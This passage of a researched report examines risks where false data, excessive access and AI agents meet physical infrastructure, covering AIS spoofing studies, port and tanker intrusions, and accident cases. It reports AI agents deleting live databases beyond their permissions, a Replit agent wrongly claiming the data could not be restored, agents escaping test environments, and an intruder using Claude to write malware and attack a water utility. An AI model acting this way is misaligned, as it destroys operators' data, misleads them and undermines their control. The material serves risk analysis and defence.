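The assumption is reasonable if the attacker can only transmit signals from outside the vessel, but weaker if the attacker has broken into the vessel's network and can change the radar picture before the AI system receives it. The researchers created their own false echoes in much the same way, by editing the data. Xia's smart-meter check also depended on readings the attacker could not alter.

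### Agents told to attack a laboratory plant

In October 2026, several trade publications reported a test by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, in which AI models attacked industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that they also moved physical equipment, including a robot arm.

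The accounts differ on what took 16 minutes. Townsend says this was the time needed to reach the control network, while Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says it also included manipulating the equipment. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security services and a laboratory for industrial systems, so the company benefits if customers consider the threat urgent. This does not make the result wrong, but it is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the test.

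These models were instructed to attack, so the test shows what a capable agent can do once it has a way into a network. It does not measure how often an operator's own agent would make a mistake or obey a planted message. Unlike a working water utility, a laboratory also has no night staff who might notice an intruder and no customers who would lose their water.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes separate tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks on the kind of controllers that water utilities use. In a 2026 experiment, an AI-written program permanently disabled an industrial controller by accident.

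In the Booz Allen test, the attacking models had to find their way from the edge of the network to the controls. The waterworks agent with an engineer's account already has access to the controls, so an outsider who manipulates it could skip that step. Townsend also reports that the models adapted when something blocked them. In the experiments with failing tools, ordinary agents also turned to more powerful tools after an error, without any instruction to attack. Blocking one command is therefore weak protection if the same account can move the valve another way.

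## Measurements of ships, ports and energy equipment in operation

Measurements of equipment in daily use can show how often data is false or access too broad, which laboratory tests cannot. The largest count of false data so far comes from shipping. GPS spoofing can give many ships wrong positions at once, and the ships then broadcast those positions over AIS.

### How to spot a false position

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues searched AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels worldwide, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. They had no independent record of the ships' positions, so they looked for movements that no ship could make and checked whether many ships had reported them in the same area at the same time.

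The first stage examines each ship separately. Software predicts the ship's next position from its recent speed and course, and corrects the prediction with every new report. It flags a report that is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. For example, a ship sailing at 15 knots covers a little under 1 km in two minutes. If its next report puts it 8 km away after that time, it would have had to travel at about 130 knots, so the software flags the report. Ordinary errors are at most a few hundred metres.

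An episode begins only when at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window are implausible, so one implausible report is not enough. It ends after two hours without an implausible report.

A broken transponder could also produce such an episode, so the second stage looks for a common cause. For each episode, the software draws a line from the ship's last plausible position before it to the first plausible position after it. If lines from different ships cross, and at least five crossings lie within about 50 km of each other, the software marks the area as a possible hotspot. That distance is roughly how far a transmitter on the ground can reach a ship's antenna. This stage excludes ships whose episodes never overlap with another ship's.

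### Thirty-one hotspots

The search found 31 hotspots, which Raymaker and colleagues graded by the strength of the evidence for GPS spoofing.

| Evidence | Hotspots | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive pattern, with outside evidence of spoofing | 13 | Black Sea, East Asian seas, Gaza coast, Red Sea, Strait of Hormuz |
| Distinctive pattern, no outside evidence | 9 | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
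| Several ships affected, less distinctive pattern | 9 | Rivers in China and Russia, Atlantic and Adriatic |

The first two rows make up the 22 hotspots with strong evidence. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, ships at sea appeared at an airport in Jordan. Near Port Sudan, ships appeared to jump onto a straight line at the same latitude as the false track that the container ship *MSC Antonia* showed before running aground months later.

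Shipowners sometimes falsify their ships' positions, but they probably did not coordinate to produce these patterns, because a typical hotspot affected ships from 30 flag states. The method raised few false alarms in heavy traffic, flagging less than 1% of vessels in each of 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing.

The 13 hotspots in the first row have the strongest support, although the outside evidence for the six in East Asia is about the region in general and consists of earlier reports of spoofing around Shanghai and elsewhere in China. The only evidence for the nine in the second row is the pattern itself. In the Gulf of Mexico, nearly 200 ships made sudden jumps on 31 December 2024, and Raymaker and colleagues suggest a transmitter on the coast or in an aircraft. But the hotspot near the Canary Islands, on the other side of the Atlantic, also peaked that day. If each event had its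 own local transmitter, the timing would be a coincidence, whereas a fault shared by some receivers might explain both. The Gulf event also appears in the US government's public AIS data, so it is unlikely to be an error in one company's feed.

Interference also appears to be common in some waters, according to Coast Guard figures in *Additional Efforts Needed to Address Cybersecurity Risks to the Maritime Transportation System* (2025), a US Government Accountability Office audit. An average of 35 ships a day experienced GPS or AIS spoofing in the Mediterranean and Black Seas in March 2024, and 117 cargo ships did on one day that April.

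Raymaker and colleagues counted 17,936 episodes of implausible navigation on 2,663 vessels, totaling 31,328 hours. The affected vessels were fewer than 1% of those studied, and about 8% of the affected vessels had twenty or more episodes. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

The total comes from the first stage, before the software looks for a common cause, so it covers bad AIS data in general, including data from broken transponders and ships that falsified their own positions. It doesn't measure how many ships went off course, because a crew may notice the error and navigate by radar or by eye.

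### What the method cannot see

The method misses sudden shifts of less than 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, and interference that affects only some of a ship's reports. It can also miss a much larger error that builds up slowly. Because the software corrects its prediction with every report, a false position that drifts by 100 metres a minute shifts the prediction too. After an hour, the reported position would be 6 km off without having triggered any check. Kravchik and colleagues used the same gradual approach to poison detectors at a simulated water plant.

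A slow drift may also be more dangerous than a jump. A crew that sees its ship plotted at an airport knows that the receiver is wrong, but it might steer to correct a drift that looks like a current. The AIS data cannot show how often this happens.

The second stage also excludes any attack on a single ship, because one ship's false positions look much the same whether an outsider, the owner or a fault caused them. In a separate analysis of some of these cases, Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their own positions, depending on how strict the test was. The tanker *Hyperion* appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. An owner could turn AIS off instead, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

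These gaps mean the count probably understates the real amount of spoofing. The data is also nearly two years old and ends more than a year before the 2026 Iran war, which brought widespread GPS interference to the Persian Gulf. Raymaker and colleagues had already found a hotspot in the Strait of Hormuz and argue that such maps could warn ships in advance. That is plausible for places where interference lasts or returns, but nine of the 31 hotspots were isolated events of less than three days, and the researchers identified all of them after the fact.

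### False positions in an AI system's data

A port might train a model on AIS records to predict when ships will arrive or to recognise unusual behaviour. Those records already contain false positions, including some caused by GPS spoofing off Gaza that was probably meant to confuse drones and missiles. Anyone who trains a model on them may therefore poison the model by accident.

The false share of the data is small worldwide. If each vessel had transmitted for only 100 hours, the archive would contain about 37 million hours of data, and less than 0.1% of them would be implausible. The share is much higher in the worst areas. The Black Sea hotspots affected at least 902 vessels, whose recorded tracks often formed similar circles in the same places. Contamination of 1% disabled some of the water-plant detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested, and a detector trained on Black Sea traffic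 could likewise classify circular tracks as normal. This is an inference, since Raymaker and colleagues did not train or test such a model.

Engineers can filter out positions on land and impossible speeds before training. This removes the crudest errors but leaves slow drifts and many falsifications that affect a single ship, which are then harder to notice because the surrounding data looks clean.

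Clean training data would not protect a model from false positions in live use. Suppose an AI agent assigns berths, and an approaching ship suddenly appears to be 200 km away. An agent with authority to reassign the berth might give it to another vessel. If the agent can only recommend the change, someone in the harbour office can call the ship first. On the University of Plymouth's test vessel, comparing AIS with radar exposed a single false ship, but a company that tracks ships from another continent has no radar picture to compare with AIS.

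### The software that runs container terminals

Shipping data can also be wrong because someone has broken into the system that holds it. In a port, much of that data sits in the terminal operating system, which tracks containers, plans where to stack them, and coordinates gates, trains and automated cranes. The US Coast Guard's annual review of maritime cyber security, published in June 2026, included dedicated assessments of these systems for the first time. The announcement, *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), summarises the result as "a Terminal Operating System is only as secure as its configuration".

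Sivesind (2026), in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, writes that the inspectors found some terminals had left login pages and administrators' panels open to the internet. Some ran core functions on Windows Server 2008, which no longer receives security updates. Others had little or no separation between the office network and the terminal operating system, so an intruder who got into someone's email account might be able to reach the system that plans crane movements.

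An intruder with that access could change a container's recorded weight or location, and any AI system that relied on the record would plan with false data. The published findings describe weaknesses that would allow this, but no cases in which it happened. They also do not show how many terminals use AI agents or what those agents are permitted to do. However, an agent's permissions matter less if other systems on its network can reach the same equipment without it.

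*High-tech boardings and old-school threats* (Murray, 2026) reports on 42 operations by Coast Guard specialists in 2025. The specialists got into an operator's system with a simple phishing attack 53% of the time. They also cracked 4,605 passwords, 28 of which belonged to privileged or service accounts. Software uses service accounts to log in to other systems, and an AI agent may well run under one. Someone with the agent's password can use all of its permissions without having to mislead the agent.

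The Coast Guard's teams assess companies that ask for help, so these figures do not describe the average port. These companies may be more careful than others, or may already suspect a problem.

Seven of the missions tested networks that used AI for defence. One well-configured system detected a simulated attack within 30 seconds, while poorly configured ones detected nothing. Seven missions are too few to estimate how well such products usually work, but they show that a poorly configured product can miss an attack.

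GAO reports that Coast Guard teams had earlier inspected more than 90 cranes at US ports made by a single Chinese company, which leads the world market. The teams found potential problems that also occur in other industrial equipment, such as poor password rules, missing software updates and networks without internal barriers, but no weaknesses unique to foreign cranes.

### Remote access on seized tankers

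In 2025, Coast Guard cyber teams also joined boarding parties on "dark fleet" tankers, which carry sanctioned oil and conceal their movements. Sivesind reports that the teams found remote-control programs such as AnyDesk and ScreenConnect set up for unattended access, so someone ashore could operate a computer on the ship without anyone aboard accepting the connection. According to NDTV's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, administrators tried to delete data remotely from one tanker after US officials had boarded it.

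The teams also found password-stealing malware and pirated navigation software. Some tankers had several AIS devices, and one had a switch for changing the ship's broadcast identity. Such AIS equipment produces the kind of single-ship falsification that Raymaker and colleagues exclude in their second stage.

The remote-access programs are an example of excess access without AI. The shipowner may need to reach a computer aboard occasionally, but the connection is open all the time, and anyone who steals the password can use it. The physical harm this could cause depends on what the computer is connected to. Rear Admiral Jason Tama, who heads the Coast Guard's Cyber Command, warned of fires and oil spills on ships carrying crude oil. A computer that handles only the crew's email could not cause either by itself, but one connected to the cargo controls might. Tankers that break the law and neglect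 maintenance poorly represent the rest of the world's fleet.

### Incident records that cannot be counted

According to Sivesind, reported maritime cyber incidents rose by 17% in 2025. Cytur, a Korean security firm, concluded that attacks had doubled (The Maritime Executive, *Maritime Cyberattacks Doubled in 2025*, 2026). The figures could both be right, because a company that tracks attacks worldwide counts different events from an agency that receives reports from US ports.

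Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. The Coast Guard responded to 36 reported incidents in 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shipboard Cyberattack Risks are Increasing, U.S. Coast Guard Warns* (2025). If that is the baseline, a 17% rise is about six more incidents. Part of the increase may come from more complete reporting, since new cyber security rules for ports and ships began to take effect in July 2025 and regulated facilities must now report cyber incidents.

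GAO compared the Coast Guard's list of incidents from July 2019 to May 2024 with the official definition of a cyber incident and judged the list too unreliable to determine how many there had been. Twenty-one entries named a weakness in an email server but did not record whether anyone had exploited it. Three had conflicting information about whether they concerned shipping, including one that seemed to be about a water utility. Another was labelled a "non-incident".

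Inspection records had a similar problem. The Coast Guard had told inspectors to begin each entry about a ship's cyber security with a standard label so that analysts could find it later. GAO read 157 entries and identified 31 that probably concerned cyber security, but none of them had the label.

The Coast Guard has since written new guidance, but GAO considers its recommendation on accurate incident records only partly addressed. The documents the Coast Guard supplied in July and September 2025 still did not ensure that staff would record the affected industry correctly.

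If an entry does not explain what happened, nobody can later work out whether false data or an AI agent played a part, so the absence of AI incidents from such a list is weak evidence that there were none. A more useful finding from the same audit is that, by early 2025, the Coast Guard had reported no cyber incident in the United States that disrupted GPS or a ship's control systems. The agency is less likely to miss a serious case of this kind than a stolen password, because a ship that loses steering usually attracts attention, but it may not discover that the cause was a cyberattack.

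### Millions of attempts

Ports' own counts are much larger. In November 2026, the Port of Corpus Christi in Texas, the largest US port for oil exports, said it faced "hundreds if not thousands" of attacks a day, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *America's Shipping Ports Now Face Thousands of Cyberattacks Each Day* (2026). The Port of Los Angeles stopped about 120 million attempts in August, according to gCaptain's *Top U.S. Container Port Foiled Around 120 Million Cyberattacks Last Month* (2026). That is nearly 4 million a day, roughly a thousand times as many as at Corpus Christi.

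Los Angeles is unlikely to be in a thousand times as much danger, and the ports probably count different things. An attacker's software might test 1,000 network addresses for 100 known weaknesses, which one port could record as a single attack and another as 100,000 attempts. Slashdot's excerpts mention probes for weaknesses, attempts to steal passwords, malware, and phishing messages that appeared to come from senior executives. A convincing message to a crane engineer adds only one to the total, though it may be more dangerous than a million automatic probes.

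A port's count over time is somewhat more informative if the counting method stays the same. AJOT's *Port of Los Angeles hit by 60 million monthly cyber attacks* gives earlier figures of 7 million a month in 2014 and 60 million in 2023. The increase suggests that attackers are automating more of their work, but better monitoring would also raise the count.

These figures count attempts to break in, most of which failed, so they do not measure harm. To cause physical damage, an attacker must get in, reach a system that controls equipment, and give an order that no interlock or person stops. Even a successful break-in may go no further than the first step. When the Coast Guard and FBI boarded a tanker in August 2026 because hackers had compromised its network, the Coast Guard said it had no reports of disrupted operations or danger to the crew (Greig, 2026, *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker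 after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*). An Iranian news outlet said the ship had lost communications for 30 hours.

The counts also provide little information about AI. In November, the FBI warned that criminals were using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks, but it has not linked the tool to the attempts at US ports, according to Matthews in *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks*. Even if it did, that would be evidence about the attackers' AI rather than any AI the ports use.

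### Flaws in solar inverters

In 2025, the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in solar inverters and the cloud services that manage them. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters also report their output and accept commands over the internet.

The 46 flaws are ways an attacker might have got in, and the count does not show whether anyone used them. The count also depends on how many products researchers examine and how closely they look, so a manufacturer with no published flaws may just have escaped attention. Flaws stay in the count after the manufacturer has fixed them, and they differ greatly in importance. One flaw in a cloud service could expose every inverter connected to it, while another might require an attacker to stand beside the device.

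The flaws do make it easier to believe that an attacker could control the reports from all 26 solar units on a local network, as Xia assumed in the simulated-grid experiments. Breaking into each unit separately would be difficult, but if all the units used the same cloud service, a flaw in that service could provide this control in one step. If the units came from several manufacturers, the attacker would probably need a flaw in each manufacturer's system.

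An attacker who can send commands as well as change reports could disturb the grid more directly by switching off many inverters at once. Misleading an AI agent makes more sense for an attacker who can only change reports, or who wants the damage to look like the operator's mistake.

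## Accident and incident reports

Unlike a flaw in a solar inverter, which shows how an attacker might get in, an accident report can trace what went wrong in one case, from the first bad reading to the damage. Accident reports are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because investigators choose cases for their consequences. If an operator notices a false reading in time, usually nobody outside the company hears about it.

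The table shows whether each of the main cases involved wrong data, a person or system with more authority than the task needed, AI, or physical harm. No case involved all four.

| Case | Wrong data | Excessive authority | AI | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Yes, from one sensor | Yes | No | 346 deaths |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Yes, a faulty content file | Disputed | Played no part in the failure | Flights and freight stopped, no known damage to equipment |
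| *MSC Antonia* grounding, 2025 | Probably, from false satellite signals | No sign of it | No | Ship aground for more than five weeks |
| Three programming agents, 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, the operator's own | None |
| Mexican water utility, 2026 | No | No sign of it | Yes, the intruder's | None |
| Tanker intrusions, 2026 | Not established | Not established | No public evidence | None confirmed |

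### One sensor and an airliner's tail

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both cases a false sensor reading led the same software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tend to raise the nose further when it is already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

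Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the events that led to the first crash in its 2019 final report. The day before the accident, an engineer replaced the left sensor with a second-hand one that read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had set it wrongly. On the next flight, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report did not mention that they had switched off the motor, and the airline kept the aircraft in service.

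A different crew took off the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had originally planned a limit of 0.6 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could activate again five seconds later, and it could keep doing so while the reading stayed high. Like the 5 m³ limit on pump orders in the water tank example, the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation but not to the total movement. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds.

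On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

Boeing later added two limits, which the US Federal Aviation Administration described in its 2020 review of the redesigned aircraft, and each would probably have prevented both crashes. The software now compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 60 on the other, so the software would have disabled MCAS on both. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never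 move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot counter it with the control column.

An attacker who falsified both readings would pass the comparison, but the limits on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser would still apply.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest evidence that false data can kill people when it reaches software with too much authority. They provide little evidence about attackers or AI agents, since nobody tampered with the sensors and MCAS, the flight control software involved, followed fixed rules.

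### A content file that stopped flights and freight

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon intrusion-detection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of the world's total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and freight companies.

Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole computer rather than closing a single program. CrowdStrike updates Falcon's code in stages, but it sent frequent small content files describing suspicious behaviour to all customers at once.

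CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the failure to a mismatch between one kind of content file, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about a program's activity, and Falcon's code, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had caused no trouble for months because every earlier file, including those used in testing, accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the software never looked it up. The file of 19 July was the first to require a particular value. When Falcon tried to read the missing item, it read past the end of its allotted memory and crashed Windows. The program that checked files before release was also written for 21 items, so it passed the file.

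CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, and staff had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and lost about $380 million in revenue. FedEx, UPS and the Baltic Hub container terminal in Gdańsk also reported disruption.

The failure was caused by accidentally corrupted operational data. CrowdStrike and its critics disagree about whether Falcon had too much authority. CrowdStrike argues that security software needs kernel access to see attacks early and to stop intruders from switching it off. Critics reply that much of the work could run outside the kernel, where a bad file would have disabled Falcon without crashing the computer.

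Checking the number of items would have prevented the crashes, and CrowdStrike added such a check within a week. A staged release would have reduced the damage even if every check had failed. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now also releases content files in stages.

An operator with many AI agents could face the same problem. If a water company sends the same updated instruction file to the agents at all its pumping stations at once, a bad file would leave it with no unaffected station to fall back on.

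### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Raymaker and colleagues write that it was stuck for more than five weeks and that salvage, recovery and disruption cost millions of dollars. They attribute the grounding to GPS spoofing, and their data shows the same pattern there in January 2025.

Before the MSC Antonia ran aground, its AIS broadcasts showed large jumps in position, including one that put it near a settlement about 80 km inland (Maritime Risk International, 2025, *Spoofing grounding*). Three days after the accident, the maritime data company Windward concluded that spoofing had probably caused it (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). An analyst at the tracking company Pole Star Global also concluded that false signals had given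 the crew a wrong position (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*).

That article calls the interference jamming, although it describes spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver usually loses its position and raises an alarm. A spoofed receiver keeps showing a position, and the crew has to work out that it is wrong. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* explains that officers who rely on the electronic chart may misjudge where they are without seeing any sign of an error.

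The evidence for false signals is strong, but it is less certain that they caused the ship to hit the shoal. No officer would believe a position 80 km inland. The crew may have followed a smaller, plausible error, or they may have recognised that GPS was useless and then made a mistake while navigating by other means. AIS data cannot show which happened, because it records the position the ship broadcast and not what the officers saw or ordered. The ship's voyage recorder might show this. The shipping company, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing when Inside GNSS wrote, and the industry body BIMCO says only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Windward and Pole Star sell tracking data, so they benefit from attention to the problem.

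If spoofing did mislead the crew, checking the position against radar or water depth could have prevented the grounding. A depth alarm is the closest equivalent to the float switch in a tank, but a large ship needs so much room to stop or turn that an alarm at the edge of a shoal may come too late. In the weeks after the grounding, an EU naval information centre, MSCIO (2025), advised ships in areas of interference to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation. Ships in the region already had reason to do so. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* quotes a warning of interference all the way from Jeddah to Port Sudan.

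Neither AI nor excessive authority seems to have played a part, since steering the ship is what the bridge crew is there to do.

### Agents that deleted live data

The best-documented failures of AI agents come from software companies. In three of them, an agent used access it did not need and destroyed something its operator wanted to keep.

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a programming service, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it still had permission to write to the live database during development. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable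 and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, had interrupted a service at the company's cloud business for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro fix a problem, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Customers in part of mainland China could not use a tool for examining their cloud spending. Amazon blames an engineer's access settings rather than the AI, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected and the agent worked with them. The agent's choice of a drastic repair and the permissions that allowed it both contributed to the interruption.

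The third case, in April 2026, concerned PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, met a login problem during routine work on a test copy of the system. The agent searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, had given such tokens authority over everything in the account. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that it wrongly assumed belonged only to the test copy. This erased the live database and its recent backups in nine seconds. Rental staff had to serve arriving customers without booking records until Crane's team could rebuild them. Railway later recovered the data.

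| Agent | Permission it held | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to the live database during development | Records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, later restored |
| Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's unexpectedly broad rights | One service in one region for 13 hours |
| Cursor, April 2026 | A token for web addresses that controlled the whole account | Live database and recent backups, later recovered |

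No outsider attacked any of these agents, and nobody falsified their data. The PocketOS agent behaved much like the models that Yang and colleagues tested, which often turned to a more powerful tool after an ordinary one failed. Crane had not given the agent the token and did not know how much the token could do, so the incident also shows how hard it can be to know what access an agent has.

An instruction did not stop the Replit agent, but a read-only account would have. Backups would have helped PocketOS more if they had been stored where the same token could not be used to access them, just as a float switch should work independently of the level sensor. The losses were mostly temporary because files can be restored from copies, but a plant cannot undo the release of water from a tank.

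In 2026, AI developers also reported agents that reached systems outside the test environments meant to contain them.

The accounts of these failures vary in quality. Lemkin and Crane each published their own account, and no neutral investigator examined either case. Both were customers angry enough to complain in public, while a newspaper revealed Amazon's case. Companies have little reason to announce that their own agents deleted their files.

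### An intruder's AI at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations using two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files and asked Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial systems, to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of those files, most of them malicious programs that AI had written.

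The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the industrial equipment and had a web page staff could use to monitor and control the equipment. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems, but Claude identified the server's purpose and singled it out as a valuable target.

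A single password protected the page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords from factory defaults and details about the utility, and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder entered the industrial network, and SecurityWeek reported that the intruder gained no view of the utility's operations. The intruder then stole data elsewhere.

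Claude also wrote the intrusion's main program, which had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and improved it as parts failed. According to Dragos, the techniques were all publicly known and the AI's contribution was speed. Claude reduced days or weeks of programming to hours and identified the industrial system within hours of getting into the office network.

The attacker used AI, and there is no sign that the utility had an AI agent of its own. The incident is relevant to physical risk because a person without industrial knowledge reached a login page where a single password protected a control system. Logging in would not have guaranteed damage, because interlocks might have stopped a harmful command.

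Dragos wrote that in attacks seen in the first months of 2026, attackers were not yet using AI to disrupt plants autonomously, and that current models gave them no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Booz Allen's laboratory test in October, in which models reached an industrial network and moved a robot arm, suggests that the models' abilities are no longer the main obstacle. Dragos sells the industrial network monitoring it recommends to operators, but its finding that the attack failed does not promote that business.

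### The tankers boarded in August 2026

US officials boarded two ships in the Gulf of Mexico on 21 and 24 August 2026 after signs that hackers had broken into their networks. The news came out in mid-September. Dryad Global, a maritime security company, identified one of the ships as the *VL Prosperity*, a supertanker bound for Texas, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026).

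Accounts of what the hackers did to that ship differ widely. According to Greig, a crew member told the Iranian news agency Mehr that the hackers had raised the engine speed and disabled the fuel and engine-oil tank while the ship was passing Gibraltar on 7 August. Mehr had a motive to exaggerate because it is close to a government that was in conflict with the United States. The Coast Guard and FBI reported no disruption to operations and no danger to the crew. An unsigned blog post, *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, quotes CISA as saying that the attackers did not appear to have taken control of the ships.

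The most serious US account came later, in Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), published on 5 October. Unnamed US officials described evidence that outsiders had temporary access to the *VL Prosperity*'s propulsion system, but they did not know how long the access had lasted or what the hackers could have controlled with it. Such access can range from reading the engine's temperature to changing its speed, so the officials' account does not confirm Mehr's, though it makes part of it more plausible.

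A third ship, carrying liquefied natural gas from the United States to Europe, had a systems failure in September that its crew reported as a suspected attack, according to Bloomberg's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026). The blog post quotes the Italian coast guard as saying that the cargo-monitoring equipment had a fault whose cause "couldn't be identified". Whether a crew blames hackers or a broken sensor may depend on whether it has just read about hacked tankers, and either explanation could be wrong.

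The public evidence so far shows that someone broke into the networks of two ships, and suggests that the intruders reached the propulsion system on one of them. It does not establish that they moved any equipment or falsified any readings. No official statement mentions AI, either as the attackers' tool or as something aboard the ships. Svante Einarsson of DNV, a company that advises shipowners, told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems if an attack disables some functions. These backups do much the same job as an interlock on land, provided the intruder cannot reach them over the same network.

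### The FBI's warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to automate attacks on companies and public bodies around the world. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to October or earlier and lists several critical infrastructure sectors among the targets. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) attributes the term "super intelligence" to an executive order that tells agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

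The warning covers the stages of an attack from exploring a network to stealing data. It describes tools that guess passwords, look for weak login pages and quickly change failed requests. It mentions no damage to physical equipment and names no victims. Skinner adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations. These organisations also have ordinary office networks, so an attack on a power company does not necessarily target the power supply.

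Most of the FBI's warning concerns attackers' use of AI, but one recommendation covers the victim's own AI systems. The FBI warns of prompt injection through emails, invoices and customer requests, and advises that no system reading such material be able to change records or settings "without human validation". It also recommends replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. At the waterworks, this advice would rule out a reporting agent that reads contractors' notes and can also change set points. The FBI presents the advice as a precaution and cites no case of such an attack.

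### No confirmed case of the central fear

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of physical harm caused by poisoned training data or by an operator's own language-model agent, whether an outsider manipulated the agent or it made a mistake.

Several events come close to an accident of this kind. Researchers used a calendar entry to make Google's assistant start a real boiler, but this was their own test and nobody was hurt. Joo and Kim's agents changed the conditions in a real research chamber, as the researchers had asked. An AI-written program permanently disabled an industrial controller during an experiment on attacks. False data probably caused physical harm to the *MSC Antonia*, but no AI was involved. The programming agents misused their access but were not connected to machinery.

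Each step has therefore happened somewhere, but no single incident has included all of them. These incidents make a complete case plausible, but they do not show how likely one is, because the steps may rarely occur together. Companies that run dangerous equipment may also be slower to give agents broad access than a start-up with a booking system.

### Why such a case could go unnoticed

Investigators can usually find a broken sensor after an accident, but poisoned training data is harder to find. If the waterworks' forecasting model set a poor target and the tank overflowed, the engineers would see the wrong target but not the training records that led to it, because a trained model keeps no list of them. To establish poisoning, they would need the original training file and a trustworthy copy to compare it with, since Shinohara and colleagues proved that no test on the file alone can always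 reveal tampering. Many engineers would just retrain the model on newer data, and if that fixed the problem, they would lose the evidence of what caused it.

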